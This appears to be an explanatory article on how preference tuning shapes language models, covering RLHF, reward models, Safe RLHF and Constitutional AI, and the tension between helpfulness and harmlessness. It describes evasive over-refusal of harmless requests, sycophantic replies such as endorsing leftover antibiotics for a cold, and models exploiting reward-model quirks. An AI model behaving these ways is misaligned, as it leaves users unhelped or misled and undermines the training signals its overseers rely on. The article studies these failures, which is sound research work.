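# Helpfulness, harmlessness and agreeable answers in preference-tuned language models

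## How models are tuned on preferences and used as judges

Preference tuning trains language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on comparisons between answers. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like it more likely. Developers usually look for helpfulness, which is how well an answer does what the user asked, and harmlessness, which is how well it avoids causing or assisting harm. Raters judge both, so a tuned model learns what they approved of, which may differ from what was good for the user. Developers also use tuned models to grade other models' answers, and any faults left by tuning may affect the grades.

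### Correcting, agreeing and evading

Suppose a user writes: "Antibiotics clear up a cold faster, so I'm finishing last year's amoxicillin. Is five days enough?" The premise is false, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. One model might reply that amoxicillin will do nothing for a cold, explain why, and suggest rest and something for the symptoms. Another might reply that five days sounds about right and that using up leftover medicine is sensible. A third might reply that it cannot give medical advice and the user should see a doctor.

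The reply that endorses the five-day course is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating a user when the facts or good judgement call for correction. The reply that only mentions a doctor is an example of evasion, which means refusing, deflecting or giving stock advice instead of engaging with the request or claim. Seeing a doctor is not bad advice, but the user still believes that antibiotics cure colds and still has the pills. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a more extreme case from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. At one stage of the project, many of the models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

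The correcting reply would still be a correction if it took a warmer tone and opened with sympathy for the cold. And if the user had written that antibiotics are useless against a cold, "yes, that's right" would have been the best answer.

In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) turn these distinctions into a test with three required conditions: the user expresses a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the reply moves towards it; and the reply loses something as a result, such as factual grounding, scrutiny of the premise or a correction that the user needed. Politeness alone does not meet the second condition. A model that changes its answer because the user has supplied good new evidence meets the second condition but not the third. Groundless praise for a weak business plan can qualify as sycophancy even if it contains no false statement. Li and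 colleagues have tried the test on only 48 items so far, which is enough to show that annotators can apply it but not much more.

A model can also agree with a false claim because it doesn't know the claim is false. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) accounts for this by counting only cases in which the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question. If a model says that antibiotics do not shorten colds when asked neutrally, but then endorses amoxicillin for a cold, it is not agreeing out of ignorance. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons, and that a fix for one may do nothing for the other.

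### From raw text to a tuned model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B before any tuning. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with senators, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answers in two sentences.

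Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect example answers to instructions and train the model to imitate them. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, needed only about 10,000 examples at this stage. Imitation teaches the model the format of a helpful answer, but the examples give only one answer per request and don't show which other answers would have been worse.

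Raters supply that information by reading a prompt and two answers and picking the one they prefer. Lambert explains that this method is appealing because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. However, the chosen answer only has to seem better than the other, and both may be wrong. A rater who sees only the sycophantic and evasive replies to the amoxicillin message, and not the correcting one, has to reward a bad answer.

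Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that gives each answer a single number, predicting how much raters would like it; older papers call it a preference model. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability. If answer A has reward $r_A$ and answer B has reward $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

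$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the correcting reply scores 2.0 and the sycophantic reply 1.2, the gap is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.449), or about 69%, that a rater prefers the correction. Scores of 12.0 and 11.2 would give the same result, because only the gap matters. During fitting, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. This is 0.37 if the rater chose the correction and 1.17 if the rater chose the sycophantic reply, in which case training narrows or reverses the gap. The calculation has no separate term for truth, which affects the reward only as far as raters recognise and prefer it.

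In the last step the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Since the reward model is only an approximation of what people want, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

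$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_0$ is the model before this training began. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. It is the average, over answers generated by $\pi$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_0$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps $\pi$ closer to $\pi_0$. Bai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, if two answers' scores differ by 0.1, a rater has about a 52.5% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one, compared with 50% if the scores are equal. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

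An experiment by the same team shows why drift deserves attention. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, then trained language models against one reward model and checked the results with the other. The two reward models agreed early in training, but later the one not used for training gave lower scores. The language models had begun to gain reward from quirks of the reward model they were trained against, and those gains did not carry over to the other. The gap widened with optimisation pressure, the usual name for how strongly training or selection pushes answers towards high reward.

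A reward model can put pressure on answers without any training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Bai and colleagues used this method, usually with N at 16, to produce some of the answers that their raters compared. The effect can be large. If a model endorsed the amoxicillin plan in 5% of its answers, and the reward model scored those endorsements highest, the user would see an endorsement about 56% of the time with 16 samples (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

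As Lambert describes it, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It increases the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against the starting model's.

Current training methods have more stages than this. Leading developers now run many rounds of tuning and use a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Preference tuning still has the most influence on a model's manner and judgement in open-ended conversation, where answers can't be checked automatically.

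### The HH-RLHF comparisons

Much of the research on helpfulness and harmlessness goes back to HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons that Bai and colleagues gathered for their 2022 paper. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and at every turn chose one of two possible replies to continue with. For the helpfulness set, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, for example by asking it to help plan a robbery, and picked the more *harmful* reply, a design the researchers advised others not to repeat. For this set, training then treated the other reply as the better one.

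Of the roughly 118,000 comparisons in the helpfulness set, 44,000 involve replies from the project's earliest model, 52,000 from best-of-N selection and 22,000 from models that had already gone through RLHF. The harmlessness set has about 44,000 comparisons, of which 42,000 involve the earliest model and only 2,000 involve best-of-N selection. So the reward model was trained on many examples of good and very good help, but nearly all its examples of handling a harmful request came from the project's weakest model.

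The researchers gave no strict definition of either quality and largely left crowdworkers to their own intuitions. They selected workers for the quality of their writing, without testing their choices against a standard. The researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples and found about 63% agreement, where chance would give 50%. Some of that disagreement matters little, since many pairs of replies are close in quality. But workers still often preferred replies that contained dead web links, even though the instructions told them that "lying isn't helpful". The researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking. The longer instructions also said that on important or sensitive questions the assistant should be humbler and encourage the user to seek expert advice. A conscientious rater could take that as a reason to prefer the evasive reply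 to the amoxicillin message.

Bai and colleagues also departed from the standard recipe by skipping SFT, which matters when tracing where a behaviour comes from. They started with a model they had trained to act as though its prompt were full of helpful, honest and harmless dialogues, then applied reinforcement learning.

### Models as judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use model judges, which are language models that grade or compare answers. This practice is often called LLM-as-a-judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of it. A judge can score a single answer or pick the better of two, and in either case the developer may also supply a reference solution. Comparing pairs scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models.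 Scoring single answers scales better but can miss small differences. GPT-4, the strongest judge in the study, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

Zheng and colleagues attributed this match partly to RLHF, through which the judge models had already learned a good deal about human preferences. If so, the models may also have learned the faults in those preferences.

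A judge's verdicts can also serve as training data. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, a model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and the reward model learns from those picks. More recent systems give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and use the resulting score directly as the reward. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little systematic bias, while those from models are consistent but biased. Noise tends to average out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias remains, and a model in training can learn to exploit it.

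To measure a judge's errors, researchers need answers that people have already marked as good or bad. The table below shows made-up results for 1,000 such answers.

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Bad answers | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the judge approves, here 864 out of 900, or 96%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad answers that it rejects, here 25 out of 100, or 25%. Some papers, including *Noisy but Valid* (2026), instead report the false positive rate (1 minus the TNR). A judge with a low TNR is lenient because it approves answers that should fail.

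The problem is hard to see in overall accuracy because most of the answers are good. This judge is right about 889 answers in 1,000, and its approval rate of 93.9% is close to the true share of good answers, 90%. If it graded a weaker model with 500 good answers and 500 bad ones, it would approve 855 of them, giving the model a score of 85.5% instead of 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the extreme case, a judge that approves every answer and so reports a perfect score regardless of how many are good.

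### Three disputes

Researchers disagree about whether helpfulness and harmlessness inherently conflict. Bai and colleagues found a tension between the two and expect it to be real, but they attribute part of it to how they collected their data. Better comparison data should remove most of the conflict if the data caused it, whereas an inherent conflict would mean that extra caution always makes a model somewhat less helpful.

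Researchers disagree about where agreeable answers come from. Lambert counts sycophancy among the biases that enter through preference data and reflect raters' habits, often ones that labelling guides don't mention. Others trace it to earlier stages of training, either the pretraining text or the example answers used in SFT. These explanations make different predictions. If raters are responsible, a model should be noticeably less sycophantic before preference tuning than after it.

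The remaining dispute concerns judges. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on high-school students' Python programs. Most of the models approved over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, much like the judge in the table. Jain and colleagues called this pattern of errors "agreeableness bias", a term that leaves the cause open. Preference tuning may have taught the models to agree with whatever they are shown. Or they may have missed the mistakes, since checking such feedback requires working out both what the student intended and what the code does. Training that reduces sycophancy should also make judges stricter if tuning is the cause, but there is little reason to expect this if they are missing the mistakes.

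## The case that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Some requests have no answer that is both helpful and harmless, because what the user wants is itself harmful. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a senator's home address, and replies get separate reward scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reply that supplies an address scores 9.6 for helpfulness and −30.3 for harmlessness, while a reply that declines scores −0.5 and 15.1. Better wording can't resolve this conflict, because any reply that gives the user the address could harm the senator.

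Many disagreements between the two scores are less serious. The same paper includes two refusals that end the same way, but the scores rank them in opposite orders purely because of phrasing. In another example, a user wants help with a phishing website. When a refusal offers legitimate guidance, its helpfulness score rises above that of a bare refusal by far more than its harmlessness score falls.

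The conflict is hardest to avoid when a model can't tell who is asking. Suppose that 100 people send a model the same question about how to open a front door without the key, and that 95 are locked out of their own homes while five are burglars. An explanation would help the burglars along with the 95, while a refusal would leave all of them without help. Training can make the model more or less willing to answer, but it can't supply the missing information about the user. A partial answer, such as advice to call a locksmith, reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because it is still less useful to the 95 than a full explanation.

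### Reward models trained on one aim

Bai and colleagues expected harmlessness to constrain helpfulness, so that learning one would partly work against learning the other. To test this in reward models, they built training sets of 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. They trained models on each set in several sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), then checked how often each model agreed with the raters on new comparisons of both kinds.

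Reward models trained only on helpfulness data scored well below chance on harmlessness data, and vice versa. A helpfulness-only model tends to score a reply higher if it does what the user asked, even if the user asked for help with a robbery, while a harmlessness-only model tends to score the more cautious reply higher, even when the question is ordinary.

Training on both kinds of data largely fixed this, especially in the larger models. Their average accuracy across the two kinds rose steeply once the training set included some of each, then stayed nearly flat over a wide range of mixtures. Small models' accuracy had a narrower peak, so it depended more on the proportions.

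A second experiment kept the data fixed and changed how much the harmlessness comparisons counted in training:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{helpfulness}} + w \, L_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Each $L$ is the loss on one kind of comparison, and $w$ took the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Raising $w$ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model.

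To test whether any two sets of comparisons would interfere in this way, Bai and colleagues mixed their data with comparisons of article summaries. Large reward models trained on the mixture did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. So the interference has something to do with helpfulness and harmlessness in particular.

The below-chance scores show that the two datasets reward opposite habits, but not that a model has to choose between them, because it could learn to sort requests first and then apply the right habit. Bai and colleagues suggest that their mixed reward models do roughly this, and that larger ones do it better. If so, much of the measured conflict comes from the difficulty of recognising harmful requests, which should shrink as models improve. The conflict would remain for the locked-out homeowner and the burglar, because nothing in their requests distinguishes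 one from the other.

### Fifty-four small reward models

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) is the fullest recent study of the conflict. They started with three sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and three sizes of SmolLM2, the largest of which has 1.7 billion parameters. From each of these six language models, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They did this with three random seeds, producing 54 reward models in total.

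They then tested the models on 25 sets of answers from public benchmarks, counting a model as right when it gave the best answer the highest score. The table gives average accuracy on six of the sets.

| Test set | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, requests to refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, requests to answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Dangerous requests to refuse | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
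| AlpacaEval Easy, ordinary instructions | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| AlpacaEval Hard, ordinary instructions | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| LLMBar Neighbor, misleading answers | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

XSTest shows the conflict most clearly. Half of it consists of requests that a model should refuse, and the other half of harmless requests that sound alarming, resembling "How do I kill a Linux process?" In both halves, the harmlessness-only models almost always scored the refusal higher, and the helpfulness-only models almost always scored the answer higher. Averaged over the two halves, they were right 52% and 51% of the time, respectively, little better than guessing. The models trained on both were right 75% of the time, so they could tell the two kinds of request apart to some extent. But they scored correct refusals higher less often than the harmlessness-only models did, and correct answers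 higher less often than the helpfulness-only models did.

Tanwar and Atanasova sum up such losses with a measure they call behavioural retention:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Suppose one model is trained only for helpfulness, another only for harmlessness, and a third for both. Retention is the fraction of the test items answered correctly by at least one of the first two models that the third also gets right. If the first two get 80 items right between them and the third gets 50 of those, retention is 0.625. Retention averaged 0.57 on tests of helpfulness and 0.62 on tests of harmlessness. It was high for ordinary instructions and simple refusals, reaching 0.96 on AlpacaEval Hard, but fell below 0.25 on some of the test sets with misleading answers.

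These averages overstate the damage. A reward model that always favours refusal gets every "should refuse" item right regardless of its content, and the formula gives it credit for all of them. When the single-aim models have opposite biases, at least one of them gets nearly every item right, so the mixed model is held to a standard that neither of them meets alone. Plain accuracy shows a smaller drop across the 17 helpfulness tests, from an average of about 51% for the helpfulness-only models to about 50% for the mixed models.

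The loss on harmlessness was larger, with average accuracy on those eight tests falling from about 71% for the harmlessness-only models to about 61% for the mixed ones. The balance of the training data may explain part of this, since HH-RLHF has nearly three helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness comparison, and Bai and colleagues had found that small reward models were the most sensitive to such proportions.

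### Does harmlessness training add robustness?

One result in the table seems to favour harmlessness training even for helpfulness tasks. The LLMBar adversarial sets pair an answer that follows the instruction with one that looks good but doesn't follow it. In LLMBar Neighbor, the misleading answer responds to a similar but different request. The harmlessness-only models scored between 64% and 74% on the four adversarial sets, while the helpfulness-only models scored between 21% and 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust against deceptive answers.

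The AlpacaEval results make this robustness doubtful. AlpacaEval Easy pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, and the harmlessness-only models scored the weaker model's answer higher 82% of the time. A simple preference for less elaborate answers would explain both results, since it would make the models look robust when the elaborate answer is a trap and incompetent when it is better. Harmlessness data could easily teach this preference, because a short refusal is often the better reply to a harmful request. To separate the preference from real robustness, researchers would need pairs of answers matched for length and polish.

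### Conflict inside the network

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict in the reward models' neurons. A neuron is a small unit of the network that produces a number, its activation, as the network processes text. For each reward model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the data for its aim. They then set those neurons' activations to zero, which is called ablation.

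Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Ablating the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness-only models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that each group of neurons supports one behavior and inhibits the other.

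General damage to the models could also explain this pattern, since nearly all the large changes moved accuracy towards chance. In the harmlessness-only models, accuracy on XSTest's requests that should be refused fell from 99% to 71%, while accuracy on those that should be answered rose from 6% to 33%. Any damage that weakens a fixed habit of favouring refusals would have this effect, so the gains on the opposing aim need not mean that anything had been suppressing it. Tanwar and Atanasova found that ablation also shrank the reward scores towards zero, which fits this explanation. The ablations do show that these neurons matter, since removing randomly chosen neurons had less effect.

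Their evidence about shared neurons is better. About half of the important neurons in the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models were the same, compared with 30% for random selections that took equal numbers from each layer. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered harmlessness by 10 points and helpfulness by 4.4. Ablating the neurons specific to either aim lowered scores by about a point or less.

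Helpfulness and harmlessness could share neurons without conflict if those neurons served both in the same way. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-aim model into the mixed model, one at a time, and recorded how accuracy changed. They scored each test +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50 and randomly chosen neurons averaged +0.38, which is good evidence of a conflict. On helpfulness tests, the shared neurons averaged only −0.04, against +0.09 for random ones, so the conflict appears only in the harmlessness tests.

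All of these results come from small models, half of them seven years old, and model size affects the results, as it did in 2022. With 135 million parameters, SmolLM2 reached about 70% accuracy on held-out comparisons when trained on either aim alone, but only 64% when trained on both. With 1.7 billion parameters, it reached 74.5% when trained on helpfulness alone, 73.8% on harmlessness alone and 73.2% on both. In GPT-2, the drop from training on both aims did not shrink steadily with size, and the largest version lost about as much accuracy as the smallest SmolLM2. Still, the largest model in the study lost only about one point, so it is risky to assume that the interference seen in the others also affects the much larger models in use today.

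### Training under a constraint

If the aims conflict, engineers can try to manage the conflict during training. The best-known attempt, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), began by having raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Raters first marked whether each answer was safe under all of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for each quality. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for advice on becoming a serial killer, and a well-organised answer ranks higher on helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness.

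Rating helpfulness and safety separately seems to have made the raters' task clearer. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

Dai and colleagues fitted a separate model to each set of rankings. The reward model, $R$, predicts helpfulness. The cost model, $C$, predicts harm, and because it also learns from the safety labels, its zero point has a meaning: answers above zero count as harmful and answers below zero as safe. Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead:

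$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers, and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. Because the limit applies to an average, very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others.

To solve the problem, they turned the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training:

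$$\min_\theta \max_{\mu \ge 0} \left[ -J_R(\theta) + \mu \, J_C(\theta) \right]$$

$J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ is the average cost plus $d$, and $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters. The multiplier $\mu$ is the current weight on harm. Training alternates between improving the language model with $\mu$ fixed and updating $\mu$, which rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below.

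At a given multiplier $\mu$, training favours the answer with the higher value of $R - \mu C$. In a made-up example, a harmful plan has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while refusing to give it has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. The plan is worth $3 - 2\mu$ and the refusal $\mu$, so training favours the refusal once $\mu$ exceeds 1. For a harmless question, suppose that a full answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a slightly lower cost of −1.5. Training then favours the full answer when $\mu$ is below 6 and the refusal when it is above 6. A multiplier high enough to stop every harmful plan can therefore make a model refuse harmless questions, which is why Dai and colleagues let the multiplier fall once the model is safe enough.

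They applied three rounds of this training to their reproduction of Alpaca-7B. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that raters marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

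Gains on both helpfulness and harmlessness don't rule out a conflict between them, because a trade-off appears only when a model can no longer gain on one without losing on the other. Alpaca-7B had plenty of room to improve on both, since it had gone through SFT but no preference tuning and gave harmful answers about half the time.

Dai and colleagues trained models with a fixed penalty for harm, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier. The choice of method can therefore reduce the trade-off between the two aims, although these comparisons relied on GPT-4 as the judge.

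*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) shows how the relative weights on helpfulness and harmlessness can change a model's answer. A small model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness refused outright a request for sexually explicit writing. With equal weights, the model also refused to write the explicit version, but offered to write a romantic scene instead.

### Preference vectors and the cost in refusals

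A later method puts off the choice of weights until after training. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, used DPO to train four versions of one model: helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful. They got the unhelpful and harmful versions by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the data. Subtracting the unhelpful version's parameters from the helpful version's gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness, and a similar subtraction gives one for harmlessness. A developer can then add the vectors to the starting model in any proportion, without further training:

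$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}} \, \phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harm}} \, \phi_{\text{harm}}$$

Each $\phi$ is a preference vector, and each $\eta$ sets how much of it to add.

Liang and colleagues compared this method with others on Llama 3.1 8B. Reward Soup trains a model for each aim by reinforcement learning, then blends the models' parameters. BFPO and safety-first DPO combine the aims in one set of comparisons. The table sorts the methods by harmlessness score, and its last column gives the share of harmless factual questions that each model refused.

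| Method | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFPO | −1.59 | 0.74 | 6.5% |
| Safety-first DPO | −0.45 | 0.72 | 6.7% |
| Preference vectors (DPO) | 3.25 | 2.00 | 10.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.44 | 1.58 | 21.2% |
| Reward Soup | 5.57 | 1.81 | 18.9% |
| Preference vectors (reinforcement learning) | 5.93 | 2.47 | 69.8% |

Refusals rise almost in step with harmlessness, which is some of the best evidence that the conflict persists under newer training methods. The helpfulness scores don't reflect this increase in refusals at all. The model in the last row has the highest helpfulness score but refuses about seven in ten harmless questions. Those scores come from a reward model, so a method can appear to avoid the trade-off even when users would find the model much less useful.

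The human ratings are more consistent with the refusal results. Participants ranked answers from four of the methods. On helpfulness, the DPO version of preference vectors won 78% of its comparisons and Safe RLHF won 32%. On harmlessness, preference vectors won 52% and Safe RLHF won 55%. The sample was small, with 100 questions and only a few people ranking the answers to each.

Liang and colleagues suspect that the models trained with reinforcement learning refuse so much because they over-optimised for harmlessness and learned to exploit the reward instead of becoming safer. In that case, the last column partly reflects over-optimisation, and the conflict could be milder than the table suggests. They also acknowledge that their method doesn't fully resolve trade-offs between aims. When they added vectors for honesty and counselling skill, the combined model improved on the starting model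 in every respect but did not reach the best score for each.

### Whether any method could remove the conflict

In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) argue on philosophical grounds that no training method can remove the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Even if everyone agreed on what the two aims mean, they would be incompatible in many situations. A tool with a narrow purpose can avoid those situations, but a general-purpose language model has no clear limits on its use and will eventually encounter them. The researchers conclude that developers should prefer smaller models built for specific purposes, whose requirements people can state and check.

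The argument is sound, and the request for the senator's address is an example of such a conflict, but the argument doesn't establish how often these conflicts arise. A conflict that is unavoidable in principle might affect one conversation in ten or one in a million, and developers would respond very differently in the two cases.

The journal version, *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), also questions whether refusal is harmless. A model that declines to tell a story about a trans person fails the user, and it may also reinforce the prejudice that trans people are not a fit subject. Developers often treat helpfulness as doing what the user asked, but a good adviser sometimes helps by questioning the request. If someone is about to take leftover amoxicillin for a cold, a reply that challenges the plan is both more helpful and less harmful than one that confirms the dose.

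How much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict depends partly on how they are defined, and the critique quotes two definitions that differ on this. In an early Anthropic paper, a helpful model should attempt the task "as long as this isn't harmful". Under that definition a guide to serial killing isn't helpful, so the conflict disappears from the ratings, although someone still has to decide what counts as harmful. Another research group defines helpfulness as independent of harmlessness, much as Safe RLHF's raters did. The guide is then both helpful and harmful, and a dataset with enough such requests will always show a conflict.

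Sycophancy is a further complication because a sycophantic reply can fail at both aims. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy as a misguided attempt to be both helpful and harmless, since assuming that the user is right can seem helpful and agreement rarely gives offence. A rater who doesn't know that antibiotics are useless against colds could judge the reply that endorses the amoxicillin plan to be both more helpful and more harmless. Separate reward and cost models would then reinforce the same mistake, and adjusting the balance between them would not correct it.

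## The case that the conflict comes from how training is done

Researchers who blame training for most of the conflict start from replies that are less helpful than an ordinary reply and no less harmful, such as recommending therapy to someone who complains about a late bus. They argue that models evade because the data and the reward made evasion the easiest way to score well, so changing both should remove most of the apparent loss of helpfulness from caution. No training method can avoid that loss in some cases, such as when a model refuses to give a user a senator's home address.

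### How early models learned to evade

Bai and colleagues concluded that their early models recommended therapy so often because training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. They traced the imbalance to how they had collected their comparisons.

If a user asks for help planning a robbery, "I can't answer that" is probably enough to get a very good harmlessness score, so a model that has learned this reply gains little by learning a better one.

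A stock refusal is also easy to learn because the model only has to recognise a harmful request, whereas good help takes a different form for every essay or recipe. A side experiment suggests that recognising such requests is easy. The team measured how far each prompt's activations were from those typical of the helpfulness data. Without any harmful examples to learn from, this distance was greater for a harmful prompt than for an ordinary one about 85% of the time in their 52-billion-parameter model. Ten harmful examples raised the figure to 94%, and even a model with 13 million parameters then reached 86%. However, these prompts came from people trying to provoke the model, and are much easier to spot than a burglar's question about a locked door.

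Crowdworkers continued each conversation from the more harmful reply, so by the second or third turn the model might already be helping with the robbery, and both of the next replies might be bad. Preferring the less harmful one taught the model what to avoid, but the comparisons never showed it what a good reply to such a request looks like.

Bai and colleagues found that the tuned model's replies to harmful prompts scored near the top of the range covered by the reward model's training data, while its replies to requests for help scored in the middle. The model had learned nearly everything the harmlessness data could teach but still had plenty to learn about being helpful.

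The researchers don't explain how this led to the therapy replies, but the link is easy to infer. A complaint about a bad day looks a little like a sensitive prompt, and advice to see a professional is safe almost no matter what the user meant. A model that has learned little about helpfulness loses little reward by giving that advice every time.

### The hostage negotiator

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't have solved the problem, because if refusing is the least harmful thing a model can do, there is no better reply for it to learn. Bai and colleagues proposed a different target, a "hostage negotiator" model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. Such a model might ask the would-be robber what the money is for, then suggest ways to deal with a debt. If the user listened, the reply would be more helpful and less harmful than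 a refusal, so the same answer would serve both aims.

They couldn't train for this with their data, so as a partial fix they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. By changing the balance, they could produce models that avoided sensitive topics almost completely or models that nearly always engaged with them. Their later model still avoided some sensitive questions and engaged with others. It declined to say who the most beautiful person is, and it answered a question about same-sex marriage only after a disclaimer about having no opinions. But it replied fully and directly when asked whether people with mental illness are crazy.

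The fix is weak evidence that training caused the conflict. Even if helpfulness and harmlessness were inherently opposed, changing the balance would make a model more engaging in one direction and more avoidant in the other. A method that makes a model more helpful without making it more harmful would be stronger evidence.

Bai and colleagues planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst. This is difficult. In early versions of the task, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful reply, which confused some of them into making mistakes.

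### Constitutional AI

Eight months later, Anthropic researchers tried to eliminate evasion. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributed it to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests. After one objectionable message, the older assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The new assistant was meant to keep declining unethical requests but always explain why.

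The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful. If a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, this model suggests an app. The researchers then prompt the model to criticise its reply against a written principle and rewrite it. The new reply says that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers train the model on many such rewrites with supervised fine-tuning, then use reinforcement learning based on a model's comparisons for harmlessness. People still supply the comparisons for helpfulness. The method used only about ten principles, which the researchers admit they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way.

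At a given level of helpfulness, the resulting models were less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels. Rebalancing the two goals could not have produced this improvement, which shows that the earlier models were more harmful than their level of helpfulness required.

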